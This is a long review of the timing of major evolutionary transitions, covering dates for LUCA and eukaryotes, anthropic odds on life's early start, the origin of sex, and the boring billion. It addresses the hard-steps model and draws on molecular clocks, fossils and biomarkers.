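Mills and colleagues present their model as an alternative to the hard-steps view that further research can test. They do not claim that they have refuted that view or that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable. They want biologists to examine whether each supposedly unique event really was unique and, if so, whether competition or a changed environment prevented it from happening again. They also want better estimates of the temperature, acidity, salt, food supply and oxygen that each step required, which geologists could compare with reconstructions of the ancient Earth. Evidence that a group originated well before its supposed window opened would count against that window.

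Other planets could provide a broader test. If life itself is a hard step, few Earth-like planets should have atmospheric gases produced by living things. If life is easy but oxygen-producing photosynthesis is hard, many planets should resemble the early Earth and very few should have oxygen-rich air. If there are no hard steps, atmospheres like those from each main stage of the Earth's history should be common, with the later stages on older planets, and signs of technology should be common on planets that are old enough. A shortage of oxygen-rich planets would be harder to interpret, because photosynthesis might have failed to evolve or chemical reactions with rocks and volcanic gases might have used up the oxygen.

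## When replicators, chromosomes and the genetic code arose

In the first three transitions on the 1995 list, replicators became enclosed in compartments, genes joined into chromosomes and the genetic code arose. No fossils record these transitions, because they began as changes among molecules, RNA breaks down easily in water, and hardly any rock survives from the Earth's first half-billion years. Comparing living organisms doesn't reveal the intermediate stages either, because every known cell has all three features.

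Replicators, chromosomes and the genetic code all arose before LUCA, the last common ancestor of all known cells, and, if life began on Earth, after the planet became habitable. LUCA sets the later limit because it already had all three. *A New View of the Last Universal Common Ancestor* (Goldman and Becerra, 2024) reports that most reconstructions of LUCA include a DNA genome, a cell membrane and a complete translation system, in which ribosomes read the genetic message and assemble proteins. Bacteria and archaea, the two main branches that descend from LUCA, share this system and are very unlikely to have evolved the same code independently.

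### The start of habitability

The Moon probably formed when another planet-sized body struck the young Earth about 4.51 billion years ago. The impact would have sterilised both bodies, so *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) uses its date as the earliest possible date for LUCA.

The earliest evidence of water comes from zircons. Rock that reacts with liquid water at low temperatures becomes richer in oxygen-18, a heavy form of oxygen. If that rock later melts, zircons that crystallise from the magma are also enriched in oxygen-18. The original rocks are gone, but some of the zircons survive as grains in younger sediment. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) uses zircon evidence to date the first oceans to 4.404 Ga, give or take 8 million years. Water could have existed earlier,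 and we can't tell from a few grains how much of the surface was wet or whether it stayed wet.

Some earlier studies assumed that life could not have survived until much later. The Moon's impact record seemed to show a burst of heavy impacts between about 3.9 and 3.7 Ga, the Late Heavy Bombardment, which, scaled up to the size of the Earth, suggested that the planet had been sterilised. Researchers have since questioned the bombardment's severity, its duration, and whether it happened at all. The apparent burst may come from the limited sample of lunar rocks. Moody and colleagues therefore reject it as a limit on the age of LUCA. If the bombardment did sterilise the Earth, the bracket would start at 3.9 Ga or later, and the evidence of earlier water would not help to date the ancestors of living cells.

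### The earliest traces of life

Microbial communities build layered mounds called stromatolites. The oldest reported ones are 1 to 4 centimetres high and come from 3.7-billion-year-old rocks in southwest Greenland. Heat and pressure have altered these rocks, and layered structures can also form without life. Moody and colleagues note that researchers have contested fossil discoveries from this period.

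An even older candidate is carbon inside a zircon from 4.1 Ga. Organisms take up carbon-12 slightly more readily than the heavier carbon-13, so their remains contain less carbon-13 than their surroundings. The carbon in the zircon has this signature, but some non-biological reactions can produce it too. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, similarly warns researchers to account for non-biological influences when they interpret early traces of life.

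Studies that calibrate molecular clocks with such evidence use younger dates. The oldest calibration point in *Abiotic sources of fixed nitrogen sustained early ecosystems* (Boden, Ni and colleagues, 2026) is 3.46 Ga. Moody and colleagues set the latest possible date for LUCA at 2.95 Ga, the age of South African rocks whose molybdenum is consistent with oxygen from photosynthesis. The bacteria that released this oxygen descended from LUCA, so LUCA must be older. On this cautious reading of the rocks, the first three transitions could have taken well over a billion years. The argument for a much shorter time depends on molecular clocks.

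### The date of LUCA

LUCA is normally the root of the tree of life, and the root's age is the hardest to determine. Errors accumulate as dating works back from living species, and there is no earlier branch to help estimate how fast the genes were changing.

Moody and colleagues avoided this by using genes that had duplicated before LUCA. If LUCA inherited both copies of such a gene and passed them on, the tree of their descendants has the duplication at its root and two main halves, one for each copy. LUCA appears once in each half, because both copies went through the same split between bacteria and archaea. LUCA must have the same age in both halves, and so must every later split that appears in both. A fossil that dates such a split can therefore calibrate the tree twice, a method called cross-bracing.

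The study dated the last universal common ancestor (LUCA) using five pairs of genes. One pair makes parts of ATP synthase, an enzyme that supplies cells with energy, and three of the others help with translation. Thirteen calibrations from fossils and geological evidence tied the tree to absolute time. One clock model, in which related branches change at similar rates, put LUCA between 4.18 and 4.33 billion years ago (Ga). Another, in which each branch's rate is independent, gave 4.09 to 4.32 Ga. The main estimate is about 4.2 Ga, with a 95% interval of 4.09 to 4.33 Ga. Leaving out each gene in turn gave compatible dates. A wider composite range runs from 3.94 to 4.52 Ga, and its older end is slightly before the Moon-forming impact.

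LUCA also seems to have been complex. To estimate its genome, Moody and colleagues compared the trees of 9,365 gene families with a tree of 700 bacteria and archaea and calculated the probability that LUCA had each family. These probabilities add up to about 1,300 families. Modern prokaryotes with that many usually have about 2,650 proteins and a genome of 2.75 million base pairs, which is an ordinary size for a bacterium. The inferred genes suggest a cell that lived without oxygen, could grow on hydrogen and carbon dioxide, and had parts of an immune system against viruses. Other organisms probably lived alongside it and left no known descendants.

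The genome estimate assumes that LUCA had the same relation between gene families and total proteins as modern prokaryotes, so some of its resemblance to them comes from the method. Only 399 gene families passed the strictest test, which required presence in both bacteria and archaea and a probability of at least 75% that the family was in LUCA. Delaye (2024), in *The Unfinished Reconstructed Nature of the Last Universal Common Ancestor*, notes that different methods identify sets of ancient proteins that only partly overlap.

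Martin (2011) raises a more basic objection in *Early evolution without a tree of life*. Microbes often acquire genes from unrelated neighbours, so the histories of their genes differ more the further back one looks, and no single tree describes them. Moody and colleagues allow for such transfers in their calculations. Even if their list contains mistakes, the conclusion that LUCA had a genetic code is secure, because it does not depend on whether LUCA had any particular enzyme for growing on hydrogen.

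### Why the date may be too old

*Reduced Amino Acid Substitution Matrices Find Traces of Ancient Coding Alphabets* (Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard clocks overestimate the ages of very old proteins. These clocks assume that proteins have always used the same 20 amino acids, but the early code probably specified fewer. When the code gained an amino acid, proteins throughout the cell may have changed quickly to make use of it. On a standard clock, this burst would look like a long period of ordinary change.

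They tested the idea on simulated proteins whose alphabet had grown from 19 amino acids to 20. A clock that assumed a fixed alphabet made the trees 21% too old on average. They then tried real synthetases, the enzymes that attach amino acids to the molecules that carry them to the ribosome. Without a limit on the age of the root, the standard method implied that life began at least 3 billion years before the Earth formed. The new model brought the root at most 3.7% closer to the age of the planet, and it also supported three of the five false changes to the code that they had included as controls. The results are good evidence of a bias, but the correction is not yet reliable, and they offer no new date for LUCA.

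The dates before LUCA show how much the result depends on the limits. According to Douglas and colleagues, the 2024 study dated the root of its tree, where the gene pairs duplicated, to 4.49 Ga. That is older than the oldest evidence of water and only about 20 million years after the Moon-forming impact. All these genes encode proteins, so some form of the genetic code must have existed even earlier. This leaves almost no time for the code to evolve, and it suggests that the clock would give older dates without the impact limit.

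Boden and colleagues ran into a similar limit. They allowed no date older than 4.40 Ga, the date of the earliest evidence of water, and their three clock models put LUCA at 4.38 to 4.39 Ga. Estimates so close to the oldest permitted date are weak support for a very early LUCA. Better calibrations would help, but *Challenges in Assembling the Dated Tree of Life* explains that usable fossils of single-celled organisms from more than a billion years ago are rare.

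### Why biologists put the steps in this order

Dating methods cannot separate the three transitions within the bracket, so researchers infer their order by working out which steps had to be possible before others. The argument starts from the chemist Manfred Eigen's finding that copying errors limit how long a genetic sequence can be.

Suppose that a sequence has L letters, that copying gets each letter wrong with probability u, and that the correct sequence multiplies σ times as fast as its mutants. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u)ᴸ. Selection can preserve the sequence only if

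σ(1 − u)ᴸ > 1, or approximately L < ln σ/u.

If copying gets one letter in a hundred wrong and the correct sequence multiplies ten times as fast as its mutants, the sequence can be at most about 230 letters long before mutants displace it. A gene of 100 letters survives because 37% of its copies are perfect, so it produces perfect copies 3.7 times as fast as mutants multiply. Three such genes joined in one strand of 300 letters would be lost, because only 5% of the copies are perfect and the strand produces them at half the rate at which mutants multiply. With the same tenfold advantage, a genome of 2.75 million letters, LUCA's estimated size, would need fewer than about one error per 1.2 million letters. More accurate copying requires better enzymes, but the genes for them make the genome longer.

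Szathmáry concludes that the earliest systems could maintain only single genes, which competed with one another. Eigen proposed that such genes could survive together in a hypercycle, in which each gene helps another copy itself. But a parasitic gene can ruin the cycle by receiving help without giving any and copying itself faster.

Compartments deal with parasitic genes by making groups of genes compete. In the stochastic corrector model that Szathmáry describes, genes copy themselves at different rates inside a compartment, but compartments with a balanced mixture grow fastest. When a compartment divides, its offspring receive different mixtures by chance. Some have too many parasitic genes and fail, while others recover the balance and multiply. Genes may have had a weaker form of this protection earlier, when they stayed near their relatives on a mineral surface or in porous rock.

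Random division can also leave one half without an essential gene, a problem that chromosomes largely solved. Suppose a compartment needs ten kinds of gene and has three copies of each when it divides. If each copy is equally likely to enter either half, the chance that a given half misses a particular gene is (1/2)³, or one in eight. The chance that it receives all ten kinds is (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%.

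Chromosomes should have arisen after compartments, because linking genes helps only those that share a compartment. A longer strand also needs more accurate copying, which early replicators lacked.

The argument that the code came last is less secure. While RNA served as both gene and enzyme, more kinds of letter would have made it a better enzyme but harder to copy accurately. Proteins avoid this trade-off because they do not have to copy themselves. But translation needs many specialised genes. A cell without chromosomes does better with a few versatile ones, because each additional essential gene is another that its offspring may fail to inherit. Szathmáry adds that cells probably needed to exchange genes to extend the code, and that this exchange would have been dangerous before chromosomes because it would have let selfish genes spread.

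These arguments apply better to a mature code than to its beginnings. Short proteins could have helped RNA molecules well before full translation existed, and an RNA of only five nucleotides can join amino acids together. Douglas and colleagues favour a scenario in which RNA and proteins developed the code together, without an earlier stage in which RNA did everything. In that case, coding could have begun before chromosomes appeared and matured afterwards. The estimated dates overlap, so their analysis couldn't establish the order in which amino acids joined the code.

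### What an early start says about the origin of life

If LUCA lived 4.2 billion years ago, life must have started within about 200 million years of the first known water. Such an early start is weaker evidence that life starts easily than it seems because, as Hanson argued, observers could exist only if life began early enough for them to evolve. Kipping calculated how strong the evidence is after allowing for this, using a method from his earlier paper *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020).

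He compared two extreme hypotheses. On one, life starts almost at once on a planet like the Earth. On the other, it usually takes much longer than the planet stays habitable. Let T be the habitable time and t the time before the first sign of life. The odds in favour of a fast start are then at least

T/(2t),

as long as enough habitable time remains after the present, which is true with his standard figures. The same reasoning that made hard steps evenly spaced explains the formula. If only intelligence is slow, it arrives in any short period dt with probability dt/T. If life is slow as well, the two events behave like two random dates. The probability that one falls in that period and the other in the first t years is 2t·dt/T². Dividing the first probability by the second gives T/(2t). The odds are a minimum because faster evolution of intelligence would favour a fast start even more.

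Kipping takes T as 5.304 billion years, from the first oceans to the end of the biosphere in about 900 million years. The result depends mainly on which sign of life he uses:

| First sign of life | Time since the first oceans | Minimum odds for a fast start |
|---|---|---|
| Stromatolites, 3.7 Ga | 704 million years | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in a zircon, 4.1 Ga | 304 million years | 8.7 to 1 |
| LUCA, 4.2 Ga | 204 million years | 13 to 1 |

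Only the last figure passes 10 to 1, the usual threshold for strong evidence. If the biosphere lasts another 1.8 billion years instead, those odds rise to about 15 to 1. They would stay at 10 to 1 even if an unknown civilisation had already existed 535 million years ago. But if LUCA lived 4.09 billion years ago, the younger end of the 95% interval, they would fall to about 8 to 1.

The calculation also assumes that intelligence was the only hard step after the origin of life. More hard steps would require life to start earlier still, which strengthens the selection effect. If eukaryotic cells and sex were also hard steps, as in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' four-step model, the same reasoning gives odds of only about 7 to 1.

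Odds of 13 to 1 multiply whatever odds someone gave a fast start before considering the date, so they do not mean that life has a 93% chance of starting quickly. A person who began at 100 to 1 against a fast start would still give it only about a 12% chance. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, concluded that the early start is some evidence that life is common but does not rule out that it began only once in the universe.

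Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reach a similar conclusion by considering every possible rate. If life starts at an average rate λ, the likelihood of the observed date is proportional to

λe^(−λt)/(1 − e^(−λT)).

As λ falls towards zero, this levels off at 1/T. They take t as half a billion years. With a T of 10 billion years, the best-supported rate is only about seven times as likely to produce the observed date as an extremely low one. They add a factor for the existence of any observers, but it excludes only rates so low that life would probably have started nowhere. This is compatible with Kipping's result, because evidence can favour a fast start and still leave a very slow one possible. Kipping cautions that the LUCA date may not hold up and that conditions like the Earth's may be rare.

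### Three transitions in a short time

The bracket contains three transitions from the 1995 list, or two from the 2015 list, which treats chromosomes as a phase in the origin of protocells. The first replicators also had to arise in this period, but Szathmáry does not count their origin as an evolutionary transition because natural selection could not begin without them.

The time available depends on what closes the bracket. Counted from the zircon evidence of water at 4.40 Ga, the possibilities are:

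| Latest date for the three transitions | Time available |
|---|---|
| LUCA according to Boden and colleagues, 4.38 to 4.39 Ga | 10 to 20 million years |
| LUCA according to Moody and colleagues, about 4.2 Ga | 200 million years |
| Youngest end of their composite range, 3.94 Ga | 460 million years |
| Greenland stromatolites, if cells with a genetic code built them, 3.7 Ga | 700 million years |
| Evidence of photosynthesis, 2.95 Ga | 1,450 million years |

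If water existed soon after the Moon formed, each figure could be about 100 million years longer. Goldman and Becerra prefer a later start, at 4.3 to 4.4 Ga, which leaves only 100 to 200 million years between the origin of life and LUCA. They find this surprising given how complex LUCA seems to have been.

A period this short would make it unlikely that all three transitions were hard steps. Extending the calculation behind Kipping's formula to three slow steps before LUCA gives odds of more than 4,000 to 1 in favour of all three being fast over all three being slow. With LUCA at 3.94 Ga, the odds are still over 300 to 1. The main exception is the catastrophe model, in which hard early steps can come in quick succession.

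All three transitions came before LUCA, and LUCA came before any group of bacteria that scientists can identify in the rocks. A reasonable best estimate is that the three transitions happened within 200 million years, but this depends on molecular clocks that probably overestimate ages before LUCA. The average would be about 70 million years per transition, but the actual intervals are unknown. Compartments might have taken nearly all of the 200 million years and the genetic code very little, or the reverse.

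## When eukaryotic cells and sex arose

The first three transitions were complete by the time of LUCA, probably by 4.2 billion years ago. Estimates for the next one, the origin of the eukaryotic cell, range from about 3 billion to about 1 billion years ago. Some of this spread comes from poor evidence, but much of it comes from researchers dating different stages of a process that may have lasted more than a billion years.

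### What had to come together

The host was an archaeon related to a living group called the Asgard archaea. The mitochondrion descends from a relative of the alphaproteobacteria, and other bacteria may also have contributed genes.

*A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis* (Javaux 2025) reports a consensus that LECA, the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes, had a nucleus, mitochondria, internal membranes, a skeleton of protein filaments, flagella for swimming, and meiosis, the cell division that sex depends on. It was probably a single cell, no more than 25 micrometres long, that hunted smaller microbes. Its full set of genes is less certain, and *Reconstructing the last common ancestor of all eukaryotes* argues that nobody can rigorously study the origin of eukaryotes without it.

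No intermediate forms survive. The closest substitutes are the few Asgard archaea that microbiologists have grown in the laboratory. These have a protein skeleton and long protrusions but no internal membranes. Similar protrusions in an ancestor might have wrapped around a bacterial partner. Javaux adds that nobody knows whether the living archaea inherited their complex shapes from the ancestor they share with eukaryotes or evolved them in the two billion years since.

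"The origin of eukaryotes" can therefore refer to at least three dates. The earliest is when the host's lineage split from its nearest known living relatives, which begins the archaeal stem. This date would change if biologists discovered a closer relative. The second is when the bacterium began living inside the host. The third is the date of LECA, which depends on which lineages survived. If one of the two main branches of eukaryotes had died out, the last common ancestor of the rest would be more recent, but the first eukaryotic cell would be just as old.

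The second date fits the 1995 criterion better, because the new way of transmitting information began when one cell inherited the genomes of two ancestors. Even this step was probably gradual. The bacterium could no longer live alone once its genes had moved to the host's chromosomes and it had to import proteins.

### The oldest fossils and steroids

Javaux describes the oldest widely accepted eukaryotic fossils, which come from a drill core through the McDermott Formation in northern Australia. The fossils are between about 1.78 and 1.73 billion years old, based on the ages of volcanic rock beneath the formation and ash in a higher one. They are roughly 100 million years older than the previous record.

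A single cell of the bacterium *Thiomargarita magnifica* can be 9 millimetres long, so large size does not prove that a cell is a eukaryote. Javaux instead looks for combinations of features that no known prokaryote has. One McDermott fossil, *Dictyosphaera*, has a wall of tiny organic plates and a round opening with a lid. The cell would have needed a complex skeleton and internal membranes to make the plates and put them in place. Much older rocks, up to 3.2 billion years old, contain large smooth-walled spheres that could have been either prokaryotes or eukaryotes.

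Javaux infers from the McDermott fossils and molecular clocks that LECA lived more than 1.75 billion years ago. The fossils alone cannot show this, because a stem eukaryote could also have had a skeleton and internal membranes. The fossils date a complex cell that may have lived before or after LECA.

Chemical evidence has led other researchers to a much later LECA. Cells build modern sterols in a series of steps, and the biochemist Konrad Bloch had suggested that the early intermediates were once the final products. Brocks and colleagues (2023) found abundant remains of these intermediates, called protosteroids, in rocks from about 1.64 billion to 800 million years old, as reported in *Lost world of complex life and the late rise of the eukaryotic crown*. Brocks told Quanta Magazine, in *Fossilized Molecules Reveal a Lost World of Ancient Life*, that the molecules "have been there all along",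 but researchers had not known what they looked like.

Brocks and colleagues attribute the protosteroids to bacteria and stem eukaryotes. They think modern eukaryotes began to appear only between 1,000 and 720 million years ago, because remains of modern sterols become common in rocks from about 800 million years ago. The review *Proterozoic microfossils continue to provide new insights* finds this picture broadly consistent with the microfossils, but notes that recent discoveries may count against such a late origin for modern eukaryotes.

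The red alga *Bangiomorpha pubescens* is the main evidence against a very late LECA. It is about 1.05 billion years old, and red algae belong to the crown group, so LECA must be older. The sterol record therefore misses at least 250 million years of crown-group history. With a gap that long, finding no sign of crown-group eukaryotes in the earlier sterol record is only weak evidence that they did not yet exist.

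The gap has several possible explanations. Crown eukaryotes may have been too rare to leave much sterol, which would tie the gap to the question of why their diversity stayed low for so long. Heat above about 150°C destroys steroids in oil, and researchers have few samples from the oldest suitable rocks. Early crown eukaryotes might also have gone on making protosterols, but this fits less well with *Common origin of sterol biosynthesis points to a feeding strategy shift*, which infers from the wide distribution of modern sterols among living eukaryotes that their last common ancestor already had them.

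It is also uncertain which organisms made the protosteroids. *Sterol methyltransferases in uncultured bacteria complicate eukaryotic biomarker interpretations* points out that diverse bacteria also produce sterols. Stem eukaryotes could therefore have made the protosteroids at 1.64 Ga, but the molecules don't prove it, and LECA could also have lived in the same seas.

### The order of assembly

Molecular clocks can date stages that left no fossils. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, built a dated tree of life from 62 genes and 18 fossil calibrations. On this tree, the archaeal stem began between 3.05 and 2.79 Ga, the ancestor of mitochondria split from the alphaproteobacteria between 2.37 and 2.13 Ga, and the last eukaryotic common ancestor (LECA) lived between 1.80 and 1.67 Ga.

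They then dated steps within the stem using genes that duplicated before LECA, much as Moody and colleagues had used duplications before LUCA. The date of a duplication is the earliest that the two copies could have taken on different functions.

For example, modern eukaryotes need branched filaments of the protein actin to engulf prey. Two proteins that form the branches arose through gene duplications that the clock dates to 2.90–2.47 Ga and 2.72–2.06 Ga. The modern form of engulfing should be no older than them, though some gene trees suggest that the duplications happened earlier, in Asgard archaea.

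Kay and colleagues dated duplications in 135 gene trees, 95 of archaeal origin and 40 of bacterial origin. Genes for the cell's skeleton began to duplicate around 2.8 Ga. Genes for moving material between the first internal membranes duplicated at about the same time, and those for the cell's digestive compartments followed from about 2.4 Ga. Before 2.4 Ga, the single enzyme complex that copied all genes into RNA had become three specialised ones, which suggests the nucleus was already developing.

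The bacterial partner arrived later. Eukaryotes keep duplicated genes far more often than prokaryotes do, so a sudden run of duplications in genes from the alphaproteobacteria suggests that these genes were already in a eukaryotic lineage. The run starts at about 2.2 Ga, after 85% of the archaeal duplications had happened. The early duplicates include parts of the machinery that imports proteins into mitochondria. Kay and colleagues conclude that a fairly complex host took in the bacterium and reject theories in which the mitochondrion came first.

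Those theories rest mainly on an argument about energy. Mitochondria give a cell more energy per gene, and some biologists think that no cell could have evolved eukaryotic complexity without them. Szathmáry objected in 2015 that mitochondria may have been necessary for very complex genomes but not for the first eukaryotic features. The largest prokaryotic genomes and the smallest eukaryotic ones overlap at around 10,000 genes, so a host could have begun to evolve these features with only a prokaryote's energy supply. The duplication dates fit his objection well.

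The duplication dates are not an independent test of the order, however. Kay and colleagues required each duplication in a gene from the alphaproteobacteria to fall after the split from that group, so it could not be dated earlier than about 2.37 Ga, while a duplication in an archaeal gene could be as old as 3.05 Ga. They acknowledge that the dates of the splits favour a late mitochondrion, and report that the result held when they varied those dates substantially. But another recent molecular clock, which Javaux cites, puts the archaeal split at 2.67–2.19 Ga and the bacterial one at 2.58–2.12 Ga. If the two splits were that close in time, the mitochondrion could have arrived near the start of eukaryote evolution.

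The evidence on the nucleus is also indirect. Its pores consist largely of proteins with no known prokaryotic relatives, and the study excluded gene families that arose within eukaryotes, since it could not date them reliably. The host may have had only a partial nucleus when the bacterium entered it.

### Oxygen and the mitochondrion

Atmospheric oxygen rose between about 2.43 and 2.22 Ga. *The origin of eukaryotes and rise in complexity* (Craig, Kumar and Hedges, 2023) notes that molecular clocks typically put the last eukaryotic common ancestor (LECA) hundreds of millions of years later, which led researchers to doubt that oxygen had much to do with eukaryotes. The connection looks closer if the rise in oxygen is compared with the arrival of the mitochondrion instead of with LECA, since mitochondria use oxygen to release energy from food.

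Under environmental gating, the proposed window for eukaryotes opened about half a billion years before their first fossils. If the mitochondrion dates to 2.2 Ga, eukaryotes appeared at most 200 million years after the window opened. But the same molecular clock dates the start of the archaeal stem to at least 350 million years before the rise of oxygen, so oxygen could have been a condition only for the later steps. Javaux doubts that a lack of oxygen delayed even those steps, because cyanobacteria in microbial mats could have supplied neighbouring cells with enough oxygen long before it accumulated in the air.

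### A threshold in gene length

A different approach uses the lengths of genes in living species. In bacteria and archaea, nearly all of a typical gene codes for protein. Three letters of DNA specify one amino acid, so a gene of 900 letters codes for a protein of about 300 amino acids. Most eukaryotic genes also contain noncoding stretches, many of which help regulate the gene. The average zebrafish gene is about 31,000 letters long, but the average zebrafish protein has only 538 amino acids.

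*The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* (Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2025) compared average gene and protein lengths in 6,519 species. The two rise together until genes average about 1,500 letters. Beyond that, proteins stay at an average of about 500 amino acids, and genes grow almost entirely through noncoding sequence. Muro and colleagues suggest that finding useful proteins became too hard as proteins grew longer, until noncoding sequences offered another way to regulate genes.

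To date this threshold, they modelled average gene length as

L = L₀e^(kt),

where t is the time since LUCA in millions of years, L₀ is 554 letters and k is about 0.00101. They measured the difficulty of the search by t/L, the time that evolution had spent per letter. This ratio is highest when kt = 1, which happens about 990 million years after LUCA, when genes average 554e, or about 1,500 letters. With LUCA at 3.6 Ga, the threshold falls at 2.6 Ga.

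The agreement between the two values of 1,500 is the best evidence for the model. The peak is weaker evidence, because t/L peaks whenever L grows exponentially from a positive starting value. The growth curve also uses living groups to stand in for their ancestors, much as Sharov's genome clock did. Muro and colleagues acknowledge that they are reconstructing history from a sort of "photo finish".

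The absolute date depends heavily on the age of LUCA. If LUCA lived 4.2 billion years ago, keeping the same billion-year gap between LUCA and the threshold puts the threshold at 3.2 billion years ago, while stretching the whole curve in proportion puts it at about 3.0 billion. Either date would fall near or before the beginning of Kay and colleagues' archaeal stem.

Even the original date of 2.6 Ga is hard to reconcile with Kay and colleagues' dates. Muro and colleagues say that genes could grow by adding noncoding sequence only after many mitochondrial genes had moved to the nucleus, so mitochondria must have existed before 2.6 Ga. Kay and colleagues date mitochondria to no earlier than about 2.37 Ga. The threshold may reflect a real difference between prokaryotic and eukaryotic cells, but it is poor evidence for when eukaryotes arose.

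### Why the dates disagree

Most of the estimates refer to different events:

| Evidence | What it dates | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular clock of Kay and colleagues | Start of the archaeal stem | 3.05–2.79 Ga |
| Gene-length model of Muro and colleagues | Average gene length reaches 1,500 letters | 2.6 Ga |
| Duplications dated by Kay and colleagues | Arrival of the mitochondrion | By about 2.2 Ga |
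| Molecular clock of Kay and colleagues | LECA | 1.80–1.67 Ga |
| McDermott fossils | Complex cells, stem or crown | 1.78–1.73 Ga |
| Protosteroids | Stem eukaryotes, bacteria or both | From 1.64 Ga |
| *Bangiomorpha* | A crown-group eukaryote | 1.05 Ga |
| Modern sterols | Crown eukaryotes that had become common | From about 0.8 Ga |

The main disagreement is over when LECA lived. Kay and colleagues report that earlier molecular-clock studies dated it to anywhere from 2.39 to 0.95 Ga. These studies use different genes and different assumptions about how rates of molecular evolution vary, and they rely on a few fossils whose ages and identities palaeontologists dispute. The later dates in this range are impossible if *Bangiomorpha* is a red alga.

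*Qingshania*, a multicellular filament from North China about 1.63 billion years old, has been tentatively identified as a green alga. If that is right, the last eukaryotic common ancestor (LECA) had already lived by then, and the late appearance of modern sterols reflects when crown eukaryotes spread rather than when they originated. A LECA between about 1.8 and 1.6 billion years ago best fits the molecular clocks and fossils, but a date several hundred million years later remains possible.

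LECA itself may never be found as a fossil. Many small flagellates have no tough wall or durable resting stage, so they leave no recognisable fossils.

### When sex arose

Bacteria and archaea usually exchange only a few genes at a time, whereas meiosis reshuffles the whole genome. A cell with two copies of each chromosome lines up the matching pairs, which swap segments and then separate, so that each resulting cell gets one copy of each chromosome. When two such cells fuse, the offspring has two copies again, one from each parent.

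The evidence that LECA had meiosis comes from living eukaryotes. In a recent tree that Javaux describes, the deepest split separates a branch with animals and fungi from one with plants and most algae. Meiosis occurs in both branches and works in much the same way. The simplest explanation is that both inherited it from LECA, because such an elaborate process is unlikely to have evolved twice with the same steps. Species without sex would then have lost it. LECA probably reproduced sexually only some of the time, as many single-celled eukaryotes do today.

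Fossils provide a much later minimum date for the origin of sex. Palaeontologists have compared *Bangiomorpha* with the living red alga *Bangia* and interpreted differences among the fossil's reproductive cells as signs of sex, which would make it the oldest known sexual organism. But red algae branched off long after LECA, so if LECA had meiosis, sex began long before this fossil and red algae inherited it.

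This affects the hard-steps calculations, in which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put sex at 1.2 Ga, 600 million years after the eukaryotic cell. If LECA lived when Kay and colleagues think it did, meiosis is at least about 470 million years older than that. The results of Kay and colleagues also suggest that bacterial genes contributed to meiosis after the mitochondrion arrived, so the modern form of meiosis probably developed between about 2.2 and 1.7 Ga.

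Szathmáry had already merged sex with the eukaryotic transition, partly because the two seemed to coincide and he thought each needed the other. In his account, selfish DNA from the mitochondrion invaded the host's genes and became introns, the noncoding pieces that a cell cuts out before it makes a protein. Selfish DNA spreads poorly among clones because it cannot pass into uninfected lineages, so its success suggests that early eukaryotes already had some form of sex. They could have started with something looser than meiosis, such as the cycle in which certain salt-loving archaea fuse, exchange DNA and separate.

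*Genome expansion in early eukaryotes drove the transition from lateral gene transfer* gives a reason why this looser exchange might not have been enough for long. Exchange lets a cell replace a damaged gene with a working copy from another cell. A fragment containing ten genes has about a 0.5% chance of including any particular gene from a genome of 2,000, but only a 0.05% chance if the genome has 20,000. As the genome grew after the mitochondrion arrived, exchanging small fragments would have repaired it less effectively, and a process that recombined all the chromosomes would have had a growing advantage.

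The argument supports Szathmáry's decision to treat meiosis as part of the eukaryotic cell's development, even though its steps may have been spread over hundreds of millions of years. He allows that some stages came before the mitochondrion and others after. If a list gives sex its own entry, the 600 million years between eukaryotic cells and sex should therefore not be counted as a waiting time. The two events may overlap, and the apparent interval comes largely from comparing early evidence for one with late evidence for the other.

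### The gap since LUCA

If LUCA lived between 4.33 and 4.09 Ga, the mitochondrion arrived 1.7 to 2.1 billion years later by Kay and colleagues' dates. The gap between LUCA and the origin of eukaryotes is 1.0 to 1.5 billion years if eukaryotes began at the start of the archaeal stem, and 2.3 to 2.7 billion years if they began with LECA. It could be as much as 3.3 billion years if LECA lived only shortly before *Bangiomorpha*.

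These figures also depend on LUCA's age, which is uncertain. If the clocks overestimate it and LUCA lived at 3.7 Ga, the gap before the mitochondrion would be only 1.3 to 1.5 billion years.

A living archaeon that branched off partway along the eukaryotic stem would help biologists separate early steps from late ones without a molecular clock, because its genome would contain the duplications that happened before it branched off and lack the later ones. To narrow the dates, palaeontologists need an older fossil that clearly belongs to the crown group. Javaux recommends studying the fine structure and chemistry of *Qingshania*'s cell walls. If this confirmed that it was a green alga, the longest possible gap between LUCA and LECA would fall from 3.3 to about 2.7 billion years.

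## What held back complex life during the boring billion

Complex eukaryotic cells existed by about 1.75 billion years ago, but the oldest animal fossils are only about 600 million years old. Most of the time between them falls in the "boring billion", from 1.8 to 0.8 billion years ago, when the air, the climate and life seem to have changed very little. Hard-steps models treat such a gap as a random wait for an improbable event. If the environment kept animals from evolving for most of that time, the length of the gap is a poor guide to how improbable their evolution was.

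### Where the name comes from

Geologists once called the boring billion the "dullest time in Earth's history" because its limestones and similar rocks all have nearly the same mixture of carbon isotopes (Lyons, Diamond and colleagues, 2021, *Oxygenation, Life, and the Planetary System during Earth's Middle History*).

That mixture is related to oxygen. Photosynthesis turns carbon dioxide and water into organic matter and oxygen, and decay uses the oxygen up again. Oxygen can accumulate only if sediment buries some of the organic matter before it decays. Organisms prefer carbon-12, so burial leaves the sea richer in carbon-13. Let δ be the carbon-13 content of limestone, in parts per thousand above or below a standard. The carbon that enters the sea has a value of about −5, and organic matter is roughly 25 parts lower than limestone from the same water. The share of carbon that leaves the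 sea as organic matter is then

f = (δ + 5)/25.

Carbon isotopes alone can't show how much oxygen there was during the boring billion, although their steady values suggested that oxygen was steady too. The carbon isotope value of marine carbonate (δ) stayed near zero, which means that the share of carbon buried as organic matter (f) was about one-fifth. A rise in δ to 5‰ would have meant two-fifths. But a sea that buried one-fifth of a small flow of carbon as organic matter would leave the same isotope record as one that buried one-fifth of a large flow.

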